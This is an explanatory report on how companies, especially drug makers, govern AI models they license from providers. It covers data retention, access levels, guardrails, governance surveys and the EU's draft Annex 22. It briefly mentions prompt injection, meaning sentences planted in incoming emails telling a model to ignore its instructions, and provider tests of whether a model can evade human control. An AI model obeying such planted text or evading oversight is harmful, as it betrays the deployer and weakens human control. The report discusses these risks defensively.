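# How companies that license frontier AI models build their own safety capacity

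## Companies that use AI models they did not train

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train these models, and most large businesses that use one license it from them. The provider is the company that trains the model and sells access to it, and the deployer is the company that uses it in its own operations or products, though some laws divide these roles further.

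When a company licenses a model, the provider keeps the weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. The company's software sends requests through an interface, the API, and receives answers. A drug maker that buys a tablet press can open the machine, measure the parts and replace one, but it can do none of this with a licensed model. It is still responsible for what the model produces in its name.

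### One request from start to finish

Drug makers collect reports of side effects for as long as a medicine is on sale, because trials before approval cannot reveal every side effect. This work is called pharmacovigilance. Suppose a drug maker builds an assistant that summarizes these reports. A safety officer at the company asks it for a half-page summary of a nurse's three-page report about a patient who took two medicines and developed jaundice. The request then passes through eight stages.

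| Stage | What happens | Who controls it | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | The safety officer picks a report and asks for a summary | Drug maker | Drug maker |
| Application | The company's software assembles the request | Drug maker | Drug maker |
| System prompt | Standing instructions: name every medicine and dose, add no diagnosis | Drug maker | Drug maker; the provider receives the text |
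| Retrieved documents | The software adds earlier reports on the same patient and the product label | Drug maker | Drug maker; the provider receives the text |
| API | The whole package leaves the company | Provider, sometimes with a cloud host in between | Drug maker, provider and any cloud host |
| Model | The model generates the summary | Provider | The provider can inspect the inside; the drug maker gets the output |
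| Guardrail | A check outside the model compares the summary with the report | Drug maker | Drug maker |
| Human reviewer | A second officer corrects or approves the summary | Drug maker | Drug maker |

The drug maker runs six of the eight stages, but not the one where the patient's data leaves the company or the one where the summary is generated.

How much the provider can see depends on the model and the customer's arrangement. OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs, which may contain prompts and answers, for up to 30 days by default, according to its API documentation. It does not train on the data unless the customer opts in. Approved customers can have zero data retention, which means that OpenAI keeps no content after processing a request, with a few exceptions. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previews a scheme in which automated checks would still look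 for misuse across related requests, but OpenAI's staff would learn only the type and severity of an alert.

Anthropic stores no conversation content by default for most of its models, according to its *API and data retention*. *Covered Models* lists the exceptions, which include the generally available Claude Fable 5.2. Anthropic normally keeps prompts and outputs from these models for at least 30 days. *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that staff can read them only through a controlled route, for instance after an automated system flags a conversation. Eligible customers can obtain logs of such access, but without these logs customers have to rely on what Anthropic tells them.

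Using a model through a cloud host adds a third party. For certain models, AWS, which resells models through Bedrock, requires customers to agree that it may retain their data and share it with the model's provider. Anthropic describes data retained on Bedrock as staying within AWS's environment. A drug maker would want to know how those two descriptions fit together before sending patient records.

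Deployers can see the least at the model stage. Many current models generate intermediate text, called "reasoning", before they answer. OpenAI bills customers for this text without showing it to them, though they can request a summary, according to OpenAI's *Reasoning models*. If the half-page on the jaundice patient leaves out the second medicine, the drug maker cannot read the reasoning that led to the omission.

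A company can check the model's output. *The Need for Guardrails with Large Language Models in Medical Safety-Critical Settings* (Hakim, Painter and colleagues, 2024) describes a prototype built by a team that included researchers from Harvard and the drug maker GSK. The system turned Japanese side-effect reports into English narratives and had three guardrails. The first measured how much each incoming document differed from past reports, to catch documents that were not side-effect reports. The second, a "hard" check with a yes-or-no result, searched the source and the output for every name in a drug dictionary. If a name appeared in only one of them, the case would go to separate handling by software or a person. The third, a "soft" check, scored how uncertain the model was at each word. One large difference from the invented assistant is that the team held the model's weights. It fine-tuned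 openly available models with 700 million to 7 billion parameters and worked with GSK's data on a private server.

### Three places where a risk can arise

Some risks come from the model. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), from the US standards agency NIST, uses the word "confabulation" for false content that a system presents with confidence. It gives the example of a false summary of patient information that leads a doctor to the wrong treatment. Hakim and colleagues point out that in drug safety, a model might add liver failure to a report that never mentioned it and set off an investigation of a nonexistent danger.

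The application can fail even when the model works well. For example, the software might retrieve earlier reports about a different patient with the same initials, or a system prompt that limits summaries to 100 words might cause the model to leave out the dose. In both cases, the fault is in something the drug maker built and can fix.

NIST observes that many risks of generative AI originate in human behaviour. A reviewer who has approved two hundred good summaries may stop opening the originals, a habit that NIST lists under over-reliance and automation bias. A colleague in marketing may use the assistant to compare the side effects of two products, a task nobody tested it for. NIST also describes risks that extend beyond any one organisation. When many companies rely on the same model, they can all fail in the same way at once, and a single deployer cannot see this from its own use.

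A harmful error may need all three. Suppose the nurse misspelt the second medicine and the model drops it from the summary. The dictionary check does not recognise the misspelling (a limit that Hakim and colleagues acknowledge in their own check), so it finds no mismatch and passes the summary to the tired reviewer, who approves it. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (2026) identifies such chains as a gap in current practice, because evaluators look at the model or the finished application and miss the components in between and how they interact.

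Researchers disagree about how much of safety belongs in the model. In *AI safety is not a model property*, Narayanan and Kapoor reject the assumption that all of it does, and compare a model that nobody can misuse to a computer that nobody can use for bad things. A reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, accepts part of this but argues that some measures work best in the model and others in the system or its setting, and that the choice must be judged case by case. The reply seems the better guide for a deployer. The drug maker's staff cannot train the model to stop inventing symptoms, so they can only catch the invented symptoms when they appear.

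### What kind of access a customer has

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, sort access to an AI system into four kinds:

- Black-box access: sending inputs and reading the outputs.
- Grey-box access: some limited internal information as well, such as the probability the model gave to each possible next word.
- White-box access: everything inside, including the weights, the internal activity and the ability to retrain the model.
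- Outside-the-box access: information about how the developer built, tested and deployed the model, which can range from a short public "model card" to full records.

An ordinary corporate customer can query the model and see its outputs (black-box access), but has only limited information about how it was developed (outside-the-box access), mostly from what the provider publishes. Casper and colleagues consider this too little access for a rigorous audit.

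Grey-box access varies from model to model, and some of the newest offer less of it. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol reject any request for word probabilities, according to *Reasoning*, the documentation for a testing tool maintained by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body. The word-by-word check in the GSK prototype computed the entropy of the model's next-word probabilities, H = −Σ p log p, which is low when one word dominates and high when the probability is spread over many words. A drug maker that licensed either of those models could not build this guardrail as designed, because the formula requires those probabilities.

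Fine-tuning, or further training on a customer's own examples, is hard to place among the four kinds. Casper and colleagues class it with the techniques that need white-box access or something close to it, but providers have sold a limited form through the API, in which the customer uploads examples and can use the adjusted model but never receives the weights. OpenAI is withdrawing its self-serve version. In May 2026 it closed the service to organisations that had never used it, and from 6 January 2027 the remaining customers cannot start new training jobs. Models they have already tuned will run until OpenAI retires the underlying ones.

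Even a deployer that can see almost nothing inside the model may be able to inspect nearly all of the application around it. It can read the code, change the system prompt, test the guardrail separately and go through the logs.

### What safety capacity means

Safety capacity is the people, methods, information and authority that let a company find AI risks and act on them. The answers to three questions show how much of it a company has.

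At the drug maker, the safety work could fall to a responsible AI team (the staff who set and apply a company's rules for AI), the drug-safety department, an outside consultancy, or no one in particular. The work may cover the summarising assistant, because the company built it, but not an AI feature that arrived in an update to purchased software. If tests show that one summary in fifty drops a medicine, someone needs the authority to delay the launch or restrict the tool to reports that name a single product, because reporting the problem does not by itself reduce the risk.

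*Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) distinguishes this work from a provider's. "Upstream" safety, the provider's side, assesses what a model is capable of in general, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or evading human control. "Downstream" safety follows traditional engineering and assesses a product where people use it. In the paper's example, a humanoid robot in a care home needs limits on the force it can apply to frail residents, while in a factory the most important control may be a way to switch off its autonomy before maintenance staff come near. McDermid, Jia and Habli also doubt how far anyone can clear a component for every possible use. One of them advised on an electric motor that a car might carry on each wheel, on the rear axle or in other arrangements, and analysing all the variants was harder than analysing one actual design.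 A general-purpose model has far more possible uses than a motor, so a provider's tests cannot replace the drug maker's.

The *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) assigns each task to the parties that have enough access, information or ability to act constructively on it, or substantially more than others have. The developer runs tests that need the training data or direct access to the model, and should also pass on what downstream companies need to know. By the same rule, the drug maker would judge whether a summary is good enough for a safety officer.

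Developers can use this division of safety work to shift too much of it onto their customers. *Measuring What Matters* (2025) proposes safety tests for applications but warns that they may shift the burden away from frontier developers, and presents them as a complement to the developers' own evaluations. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that software providers have in some settings pushed risk management onto users who lacked practical control. Some work shifts to the customer anyway when it uses a model through an API. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) point out that many of the guardrails in a consumer product such as ChatGPT may be missing from the API, so companies that use the API have to supply their own. They found little or no published research on how widely or how well companies do so.

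Existing departments already do much of this work under other names. At a drug maker that uses a model to summarize nurses' reports, for example, the privacy team handles patients' names, security handles sentences planted in incoming emails that tell the model to ignore its instructions, and quality control checks for omitted medicines, as it did long before language models. These departments are less likely to catch a tool that passes all their checks but still misleads people because reviewers trust it too much or someone has put it to a new use. The overlap also makes safety capacity hard to count. Counting only people with "AI" in their job titles misses the pharmacist who checks the summaries every morning, while counting every privacy lawyer overstates capacity.

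### The kinds of evidence and their weaknesses

Surveys cover the most companies, but respondents describe their own employers, and some of the firms that run surveys also sell governance services. Company case studies give more detail about named teams and tools, but the company decides which details to include. Researchers who interview or observe staff can find out what happens when a safety team objects to a launch, but only at the few companies that give them access.

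Laboratory experiments can show what a tester with a given kind of access can find. They often use small or open models and planted faults, so their results may not apply to a licensed frontier model. Tests of finished applications are closer to real use, but each result applies only to one application at one time. Contracts and laws set out each party's duties but are not evidence that the parties carry them out.

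Records from deployed systems would settle many of these questions, but outsiders rarely get them. Strauss and colleagues examined 1,178 papers on AI safety and reliability by five leading AI companies and six US universities. Only 4 per cent of the companies' papers and 6 per cent of the universities' dealt with high-stakes deployment issues, such as medical and financial uses or hallucinations. They sorted the papers using an AI model and keyword searches, so the percentages are approximate. NIST (2026) held three workshops and reviewed the literature on monitoring AI after deployment. It reports repeated calls for guidance on basic methods such as field studies and incident tracking.

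## What surveys say about staffing, reporting lines and the review of purchased AI

The *AI Governance Profession Report 2025* is one of the more detailed surveys of AI governance staff. The IAPP, a professional association for people who work in privacy and AI governance, published it in 2025 in partnership with Credo AI, which sells AI governance software. More than 670 people in 45 countries responded in spring 2024. About 77 per cent said their organisation was working on AI governance. The share was close to 90 per cent at organisations that already used AI and 30 per cent at those that did not.

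Large organisations were much more likely to be working on AI governance. Roughly 94 per cent of those with 25,000 employees or more were doing so, compared with about 46 per cent of those with fewer than 100. These figures are estimates calculated from the percentages IAPP gives for the sizes of organisations that answered yes and of those that answered no.

### Who answers these surveys

The 77 per cent is a share of people, although the report calls them "surveyed organizations", and several may work for the same company. The respondents are also an unusual group. The IAPP sent the next year's edition of its governance survey to its own members (Jones, Kanthasamy and LaLonde, 2025, *Organizational Digital Governance Report 2025*). In a separate salary survey of more than 1,600 people, at least 77 per cent held an IAPP certificate (Kanthasamy and Jones, 2025, *Salary and Jobs Report 2025-26*).

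People tend to join such an association because their employer has given them privacy or AI governance work, so companies with nobody in that kind of job will rarely appear in the sample. Suppose, for example, that 400 out of 1,000 companies work on AI governance and employ five association members each, while the other 600 employ one each. If every member is asked whether their company works on AI governance, 2,000 of the 2,600 answers will be "yes". The survey result will be 77 per cent, although the true share of companies is 40 per cent.

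This arithmetic suggests that the IAPP's figure is too high for companies in general, but it cannot show by how much, because nobody knows the real ratio. The error is probably smaller for very large companies, since most of them employ privacy staff whether or not they have done anything about AI.

The organisations behind the surveys also have commercial interests in AI governance, which affect the questions they ask but do not make their numbers wrong. The IAPP is a non-profit, but it sells training and an AI governance certificate, and its report prints a recommendation of that certificate from an executive at the technology company HCLTech. The accounting and consulting firm EY sponsored an earlier IAPP report on the same subject (2024). The commercial interest is more obvious in *The 2025 AI-Ready Governance Report* (2025) from OneTrust, which sells governance software. OneTrust polled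 1,250 "governance-focused IT decision-makers", and 82 per cent of them said that AI risks had accelerated the need to modernize governance.

### What "working on AI governance" can mean

Companies with very different arrangements could tell the IAPP that they are "working on AI governance", including some that have done very little. The IAPP's report profiles seven companies. At Mastercard, a core team of lawyers, compliance officers, policy experts and data scientists screens AI projects, and a council of senior leaders reviews any that might be high-risk. Randstad, a staffing company, has no independent AI governance department but has freed some employees to do the work. The IAPP also observes that companies often have a written policy but no dedicated staff until they decide that AI is strategically important.

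Only 49 per cent of respondents whose organisations were working on AI governance said their organisation had an AI governance committee, even counting committees that also discuss other topics. Across the whole sample, the figure was 39 per cent.

Written policies are more common. In a survey that Stanford's Institute for Human-Centred AI (HAI) conducted with the consulting firm McKinsey, published in the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), only 11 per cent of respondents reported having no responsible AI policies, down from 24 per cent a year earlier. These figures come from a question about the effects of such policies, where "have not implemented" was one of the options, and they exclude respondents who selected no answer.

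McKinsey's *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026) draws on a survey of about 500 organisations, conducted between December 2025 and January 2026. The respondents were responsible for, or expert in, AI governance, risk management or AI investment, so this survey also over-represents companies that have such people. It includes no responses from China.

Team sizes are harder to establish. IAPP describes most AI governance teams as small and saw no sign in 2024 that they would grow significantly in 2025. Asked how many people organisations would need for AI governance over the following year, 78 per cent of respondents gave a number between one and ten. A few large answers pulled the average up to 9.8.

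The IAPP's one-page summary presents the same answers as showing that 98 per cent of organisations needed additional employees. Elsewhere, the report describes them as the number of people organisations expected "to task" with AI governance, which could include people already doing it. Only 8 per cent of organisations were recruiting AI governance professionals at the time, so most probably meant to give the work to existing staff.

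Many of those staff work in privacy, and privacy teams may be getting smaller. ISACA (2026), an association for IT audit and security professionals, surveyed more than 1,800 privacy professionals and found that the median privacy team had five people, down from eight a year earlier. Some of that drop could come from different people answering the survey. But 57 per cent of the IAPP's respondents expected their privacy department to become more involved in AI governance, so smaller teams could have more of that work to do.

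The IAPP's staffing figures are also old for this field. Its 2026 reports have focused on other subjects, such as compliance software in Jones (2026), *RegTech Report 2026*. Meanwhile, use of AI agents, which carry out several steps of a task on their own, has grown. Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026) report in *The state of AI in 2026*, based on a general business survey by McKinsey, that the share of respondents at large organisations who reported scaling up agents rose from 27 to 40 per cent in a year. A team that was big enough in spring 2024 may have far more to review now.

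### Which department does the work

Very few organisations in the IAPP survey had a separate department for AI governance. The privacy department had primary responsibility in 22 per cent of organisations, legal and compliance in another 22 per cent, and IT in 17 per cent. IAPP also says that half of AI governance professionals work in ethics, compliance, privacy or legal teams. That figure equals the combined share of organisations where those teams have primary responsibility, so it seems to describe organisations rather than professionals.

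Stanford HAI's survey put information security first, at 21 per cent, and legal at only 6 per cent. Much of the difference between the two surveys disappears when similar departments are added together, because the surveys divide departments differently. Stanford HAI, for example, counts privacy as part of information security and groups compliance with risk.

| Department with primary responsibility | IAPP, spring 2024 | Stanford HAI, winter 2025–26 |
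|---|---|---|
| Privacy and security | 27% | 21% |
| Legal, risk, compliance and ethics | 32% | 30% |
| IT, engineering and data | 27% | 21% |
| Dedicated AI governance roles | Very few | 17% |
| No department | Not given | 5% |

The largest remaining difference is in dedicated roles. They may have become more common between the two surveys, or McKinsey may have reached more companies that have them. Stanford HAI misleadingly states in one of its highlights that AI-specific governance roles "grew 17%" in 2025. The underlying chart shows the share of organisations giving such roles primary responsibility, not the number of jobs, and that share rose from 14 to 17 per cent.

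### Whom the teams report to

The most senior AI governance employee reported to the general counsel or head of legal in 23 per cent of the IAPP's sample, to the chief executive in 17 per cent and to the chief information officer in 14 per cent. Reporting lines mostly followed the department that ran AI governance. Where legal and compliance ran it, 56 per cent reported to the general counsel, and where IT ran it, 43 per cent reported to the chief information officer. Reporting to the chief executive was more common in smaller organisations, which may only be because they have few layers of management.

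How senior AI governance looks in a survey depends on the question. In KPMG's third-quarter survey of 2026, 54 per cent of organisations worldwide, and 64 per cent in the UK, placed accountability for AI with their top executives, according to The Datatech Times' *KPMG* (2026), a trade article based on the firm's announcement. In the IAPP survey, the most senior AI governance employee was a top executive in only 11 per cent of cases, and was most often a senior vice president, vice president or director. Both findings can be true of the same company, because an executive can be accountable for AI while the person who reads the test results works three levels below.

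If the drug maker's tests show that summaries are leaving out medicines, a reporting line gives some idea of how many people have to pass that finding on before it reaches someone who can delay the launch. It doesn't show whether anyone has ever delayed a launch.

Both surveys link clear responsibility to better results, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. McKinsey scores companies on a four-level "maturity" scale, where level 2 means a company is still integrating responsible AI practices and level 3 means all the necessary ones are in place. Organisations with clear ownership, particularly by AI governance roles or by audit and ethics teams, averaged 2.6, while those with no clearly accountable department averaged 1.8. Respondents described their own companies, and McKinsey, which designed the scale, also advises companies on the subject. Companies that take AI risk seriously may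 also be more likely both to appoint an owner and to adopt more practices.

IAPP concludes that privacy and ethics departments are likely to be better choices to lead AI governance. It bases this on respondents' confidence in complying with the EU AI Act. Where the privacy department was in charge, 67 per cent were somewhat or totally confident, compared with 74 per cent for ethics and compliance and 36 per cent for IT. But many respondents probably work in privacy and may rate their own department generously. Organisations that left AI governance to IT were also less likely to use AI, so they had less reason to prepare.

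Companies can also overestimate what they could prove in an audit. O'Bannon (2026), in *74% of Enterprises Say They Are Audit-Ready for AI*, reports that 74 per cent of enterprises consider themselves ready for an audit and 27 per cent are. The size of such a gap depends on how strictly the assessor defines "ready".

### What the teams lack

Respondents most often complain that people do not understand the technology. In the IAPP survey, 49 per cent named a lack of understanding of AI as a challenge, and the same share named a lack of understanding of the organisation's compliance obligations. Stanford HAI similarly reports that 59 per cent of respondents named gaps in knowledge and training as a main obstacle to responsible AI, up from 51 per cent a year earlier. This is one of the more reliable findings because the two surveys agree despite using different samples and wording.

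How hard it is to hire experts is less clear. IAPP's chart of challenges gives 31 per cent for a shortage of qualified AI professionals, while the summary of the same report gives 23.5 per cent for difficulty finding them.

Measurement is another weak point. When the IAPP asked about difficulties in reporting on AI governance, 61 per cent of respondents cited a lack of tangible metrics, and 44 per cent said they had no clear mandate. Only 10 per cent cited a lack of board support as a challenge in the governance work itself. A team can therefore have the board's support but no agreed way to show whether the company's AI is getting safer.

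In the IAPP survey, 64 per cent of respondents called their AI governance budget insufficient and 18 per cent called it sufficient. Among those with budgets above $5 million, 62 per cent thought they had enough. Where privacy or legal departments were in charge, about two-thirds of budgets were below $100,000. If salaries come out of the budget, less than $100,000 would not cover the median pay of one person working only in AI governance, which was $151,800 in Kanthasamy and Jones's survey.

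Complaints about money have continued. *Digital Risk Report 2026* (LaLonde and Jones, 2026) asked nearly 600 governance professionals to each choose their three biggest digital risks from a list of 23. About 77 per cent chose at least one risk from inside their own organisation, a category that includes insufficient budgets and outdated processes.

Stanford HAI's spending figures are much higher. Among companies with at least $30 billion in revenue, 41 per cent expected to spend $25 million or more on responsible AI, and 22 per cent expected to spend at least $50 million. Company size explains part of the difference. The definition of spending is also broader, covering technical systems and legal services as well as specialist staff, and the figures are for planned rather than actual spending. A large consumer goods maker could report high or low spending depending on whether it counts security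 software it would have bought anyway.

In the same survey, the share of companies that rated their response to AI incidents "excellent" fell from 28 to 18 per cent in a year. However, only 8 per cent of organisations, about 40 out of 500, reported any incidents. With so few answers, chance alone could produce a ten-point change.

### Differences between sectors

IAPP breaks its results down by revenue, headcount and location, but not by industry. McKinsey does compare industries, and its earlier survey found only small differences. McKinsey's *Insights on responsible AI from the Global AI Trust Maturity Survey* reports an average maturity score of 2.0 among more than 750 leaders in 38 countries. The leading sectors scored 2.1. They were technology, media and telecommunications, and financial and professional services, which includes consulting firms.

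In the newer survey, McKinsey names technology, media and telecommunications, along with financial services, as the leaders. It does not single out drug makers or consumer goods companies in either edition.

Small samples make it hard to compare industries closely. The general business survey by Tinkoff and colleagues had 1,719 respondents, but only 64 were in pharmaceuticals and medical products, 128 in consumer goods and retail, and 230 in professional services. Even if these were random samples, a result near 50 per cent would have a margin of error of about 12 points for pharmaceuticals, 9 for consumer goods and 6 for professional services. If McKinsey's survey of 500 organisations had the same mix of industries, it would include about 19 from pharmaceuticals and medical products, too few to establish whether drug makers are ahead of consumer goods companies.

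### Whether companies review the AI they buy

In a 2023 survey by *MIT Sloan Management Review* and BCG, 53 per cent of the 1,240 respondents worked for organisations that relied entirely on AI tools from other companies. Respondents attributed 55 per cent of AI failures to such tools, and a fifth of the organisations using them did not evaluate their risks at all.

The 55 per cent of failures that came from bought tools is roughly what one would expect if those tools were no worse than others. Organisations that use only bought tools can only have failures in bought tools, and they make up 53 per cent of organisations, so they alone would account for 53 per cent of failures if failures were spread evenly. The more useful number is the fifth of organisations that did no evaluation, though it doesn't show what the other four-fifths did, since reading a supplier's brochure and running a thousand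 test cases could both count as an evaluation.

The IAPP and McKinsey surveys used different questions, so comparing them cannot establish whether that fifth has shrunk. The closest IAPP figure is that only 24 per cent of respondents expected their vendor management department to become more involved in AI governance, less than half the share for privacy, legal, security or IT. The figure was higher where the AI governance team was larger, at 42 per cent for teams of 11 to 20 people compared with 23 per cent for teams of up to ten. Privacy or security staff may review suppliers themselves, so a low figure does not prove that nobody does. But vendor managers usually hold the contract and hear about renewals and product changes, so a governance team that rarely talks to them could easily miss an AI feature that arrives in an update.

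TELUS, a Canadian telecommunications company that the IAPP profiled, put outside providers' models on its own software platform, where employees could use a set of approved tools. According to the IAPP, the company relied on its control of the platform and its agreements with the providers to protect its data. Before TELUS releases an AI system, its "Purple Team", which employees from any department can join, tries to break the system and suggests fixes.

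More of this work may move inside companies, because some are building software instead of buying it. In the survey by Tinkoff and colleagues, 32 per cent of respondents said their organisation had decided against buying at least one software product or feature because it could build its own with AI coding agents. Technology and healthcare companies reported this most often, followed by professional services and energy and materials. If the replacement runs on a licensed model, the company has no software supplier to send a questionnaire to and has to test the application itself.

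## Case studies of drug makers and consumer goods companies

The board of AstraZeneca, an Anglo-Swedish drug maker, published principles for AI in November 2020, two years before ChatGPT appeared. The principles cover privacy, security, explainability, transparency, fairness and accountability, and require AI systems to put people first and benefit society. *Challenges and best practices in corporate AI governance* (Mökander, Sheth and colleagues, 2022) describes how the company tried to turn these principles into procedures.

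The team helped to run the roll-out for 12 months. Two of its five members, both at Oxford, observed the company's internal work on AI governance for two years, according to a footnote in the preprint by Mökander and colleagues. The other three worked for AstraZeneca, and a studentship named after the company funded one Oxford member's doctoral research. The account is therefore detailed, but it comes largely from people who ran the programme. It includes no example of a project that the programme stopped.

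### How AstraZeneca set its rules before generative AI

AstraZeneca let its business areas build their own AI governance because the areas differed in aims, digital experience and ways of working. For the company as a whole, staff then wrote guidance documents that broke each principle into more concrete requirements, and compiled a "Responsible AI playbook", an online collection of guidelines for developing, testing and deploying AI systems. The company also set up an internal consultancy service and an "AI resolution board" to spread good practice, educate staff and monitor projects, and commissioned an independent audit.

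AstraZeneca held "countless meetings" to decide which systems its rules should cover. The scope needed to be narrow enough to spare harmless tools excessive paperwork but broad enough that risky ones were reviewed. Mökander and colleagues describe a trade-off between how precise a scope is, how easy it is to apply and how widely it applies. AstraZeneca stopped looking for an exact definition of AI and instead wrote a document describing the characteristics of the systems it meant to cover, with examples. It classified those systems as low, medium or high risk, with stricter requirements at each higher level.

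The examples have probably become outdated faster than the risk levels. AstraZeneca was already using language models to prioritise side-effect reports, so an employee in 2021 could have recognised such a tool as AI. A writing assistant added in an office software update is harder to match to a list of examples from that period, but an employee can still ask what would happen if it got a patient's dose wrong.

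The company had to harmonise standards across business areas that worked independently and across suppliers in many countries. Mökander and colleagues argue that a company must apply the same requirements to the AI it builds and the AI it buys, because otherwise a manager can avoid the stricter review by outsourcing a risky project. This argument applies directly to licensed models, although the study predates their wide use.

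AstraZeneca could apply the same requirements across its business areas without using the same checklist for each. The study distinguishes compliance assurance, which compares an organisation's procedures with laws and regulations, from risk assurance, in which auditors ask each business area how it finds and manages risks. AstraZeneca's areas faced different regulations, so a single compliance audit was not always practical, but an auditor could ask all of them the same open questions. One drawback is that two areas can give well-argued but different answers about the same model.

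AstraZeneca made the least progress on measuring results. Scores for fairness or transparency are hard to construct, and people may start to aim for the score itself. Counting completed procedures is easier but encourages box-ticking. Mökander and colleagues conclude that such indicators mainly serve to start discussions that influence design choices. That may be sensible advice for a project meeting, but the company still has no measure of whether its AI became safer. Many of the IAPP's respondents had the same problem two years later.

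The study reports that about four full-time staff worked on putting AI governance in place across AstraZeneca after the principles came out. Employees also spent around 2,000 hours on the audit in late 2021, a little more than one person's working year, and the company also paid for the audit itself. The study lists better data security and easier recruitment among the benefits of good governance, but it cites other research for these and does not measure them at AstraZeneca.

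### Novartis and Sanofi

Novartis, a Swiss drug maker whose chief executive sits on Anthropic's board, published its first commitment on responsible AI in 2021 and added an AI Risk and Compliance Management Framework in 2024. According to Novartis, the framework rates uses of AI as low, mid or high risk, or as forbidden, and incorporates the risk classes of the EU AI Act. It covers systems that Novartis develops itself, develops with partners or buys. People from several departments take part in the risk assessment.

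The company's public description omits the number of assessments, any example of a forbidden use, and how the framework treats one model with many uses. The same licensed model could translate a canteen menu and draft a letter to a doctor about a side effect, and a sensible assessment would have to rate these uses separately.

At a conference in Barcelona in April 2026, Kathrin Hahn, Novartis's lead for data privacy, digital and AI, called the company's approach "integrated assurance". This means bringing governance, risk management, compliance and internal controls into one framework, according to the trade publication Pharmaceutical Technology. Hahn also wants AI risk and compliance structures inside the business functions, with monitoring, audits and named people accountable at the working level.

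Staff embedded in a department know its work. Someone in drug safety will notice at once that a summary has left out the second medicine, while a central AI team might not know that the omission matters. But embedded staff will find it harder to object to a tool if they report to the manager who wants it launched. The article mentions audits, which could reduce this problem, but not whom the embedded staff report to.

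The business school IMD describes an alliance between the French drug maker Sanofi, OpenAI and Formation Bio, a drug development company, to build language-model agents customised with Sanofi's own data. One resulting tool, Muse, produces clinical trial recruitment materials in several languages, and Sanofi planned to use it first in a late-stage trial of a multiple sclerosis treatment. Sanofi also has a Responsible AI Working Committee and an AI Risk Assessment.

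IMD's account of Sanofi's work with OpenAI is second-hand and admiring, and gives little detail about how it works. A mistranslated sentence in a recruitment leaflet could mislead a patient about the risks of joining a trial, so it would be useful to know who checks each language and what error rate Sanofi accepts. Joint development may give Sanofi's staff better access to OpenAI's engineers than an ordinary customer has, but IMD does not describe any access to the model weights or to OpenAI's own safety tests.

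### What it means to validate a computer system

Drug makers had strict rules for software long before language models. In the factory, these rules are part of good manufacturing practice (GMP), the mandatory standards for making medicines. Validating a computer system means producing documented evidence that it reliably does what the company intends. Staff write down the intended use, decide what counts as a pass, run the tests, investigate any failures and approve the system. They must then assess every later change and decide whether to retest.

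In the EU, the main rules are in Annex 11 of the GMP guidelines. European Pharmaceutical Review, a trade journal, pointed out that Annex 11 was last substantially updated in 2011 and was not written with machine learning in mind. Companies also use GAMP 5, an industry guide to validation. According to Scilife, which sells quality-management software to drug makers, the existing rules apply to AI until the EU adopts a dedicated annex.

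Validation is easiest when the same input always produces the same output. Suppose a conventional program sorts reports of production faults by severity. If it correctly rates a report of a broken seal as serious once, it will do so every time unless someone changes the program. A language model may rate the same report differently on two runs, because it usually picks each word at random from the probable next words.

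This greatly increases the number of runs a test needs. Suppose a model wrongly rates one report as minor in 5 per cent of runs. A single run will miss the fault 95 per cent of the time, and ten runs will reveal it only about 40 per cent of the time. The drug maker would have to run the report 59 times to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing the fault, and do the same for every other report in the test.

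Drug makers also have a problem when a provider updates or retires a model, because their test results then describe a model they no longer use. Choosing a fixed version helps only for as long as the provider offers it. In an ordinary validated system, by contrast, the drug maker decides when to change the software and can wait until it has finished testing.

### The EU's draft Annex 22

European regulators responded to these difficulties by proposing to keep language models out of the most important manufacturing work. In July 2025, the European Commission and PIC/S, an international body of medicines inspectorates, issued a draft of *Annex 22* for consultation. The draft covers AI models in "critical" applications, meaning those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. It allows only models that stay fixed during use and give identical outputs for identical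 inputs. It states that generative AI and large language models "should not be used in critical GMP [good manufacturing practice] applications".

Even without this exclusion, a licensed language model would have trouble meeting the draft's other requirements. Drapeau (2026), in *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP*, singles out those on test data, explanations and confidence scores. The table includes two more.

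| Requirement in the draft | Difficulty with a licensed language model |
|---|---|
| Test data played no part in training | The drug maker does not know what the provider trained the model on |
| The system records which features of the input led to a result | The model can write an explanation, but this may not be how it reached the answer |
| The system logs its confidence, and unclear cases can count as "undecided" | Word probabilities do not measure truth, and some new models do not supply them |
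| The drug maker has and reviews documents on training and testing, even if a supplier did the work | The drug maker mostly sees what the provider chooses to publish |
| The drug maker assesses every change to the model | The provider decides when the model changes |

The requirement on test data may be easier to meet than Drapeau suggests. Under the draft, a company can collect its test data after training ends. A drug maker could therefore test a model on confidential production records from the months after the model's release, as long as the provider had not used them for further training. The requirements on explanations and changes are harder to meet, because the drug maker depends on the provider for both.

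The draft still allows language models to do less critical work, with qualified staff responsible for checking that the output is suitable. For models that qualify for critical work, a company can test less if a person makes the decision, but it must then monitor that person's training and consistency as it would for any manual process, and it may have to review every output. Under the draft, a model should also perform at least as well as the process it replaces, so a company has to measure how often its staff make mistakes today.

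A case from one drug maker shows how such human review can fail. In Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, the consultant Sachin Bhandari describes a client in Europe that had built a tool to classify deviations from approved manufacturing procedures. The quality team had to approve the risk level the tool proposed for each deviation, and each proposal looked reasonable.

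When Bhandari and the client compared several months of results by site, they found that one site had only medium and low ratings. The tool's training data came from a site that made sterile products, but this site did packaging. When reports lacked words such as "sterile", the tool rated deviations too low, including some that should have been rated high-risk. The client now requires a formal change and an assessment before anyone uses the tool at a site whose data was not in the training set.

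Bhandari sells compliance advice and does not name the client, so nobody else can check the story. But the mistake is plausible, and checking every output did not prevent it. With a licensed model, the client could not have fixed the problem the same way, because it would not have known which kinds of factory appeared in the training data. It would have had to test the model at each site and compare the results.

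The exclusion of language models may not last. The consultation drew about 1,300 comments, and GMP Publishing's *European GMP Regulations* reports that many respondents wanted regulators to judge each use by its importance and purpose rather than ban a technology. Their argument has some merit, because human inspectors also give varying answers, and companies manage that variation under GMP through training and monitoring. But a flaw in a model can affect every site that uses it, rather than a single shift as one person's lapse would.

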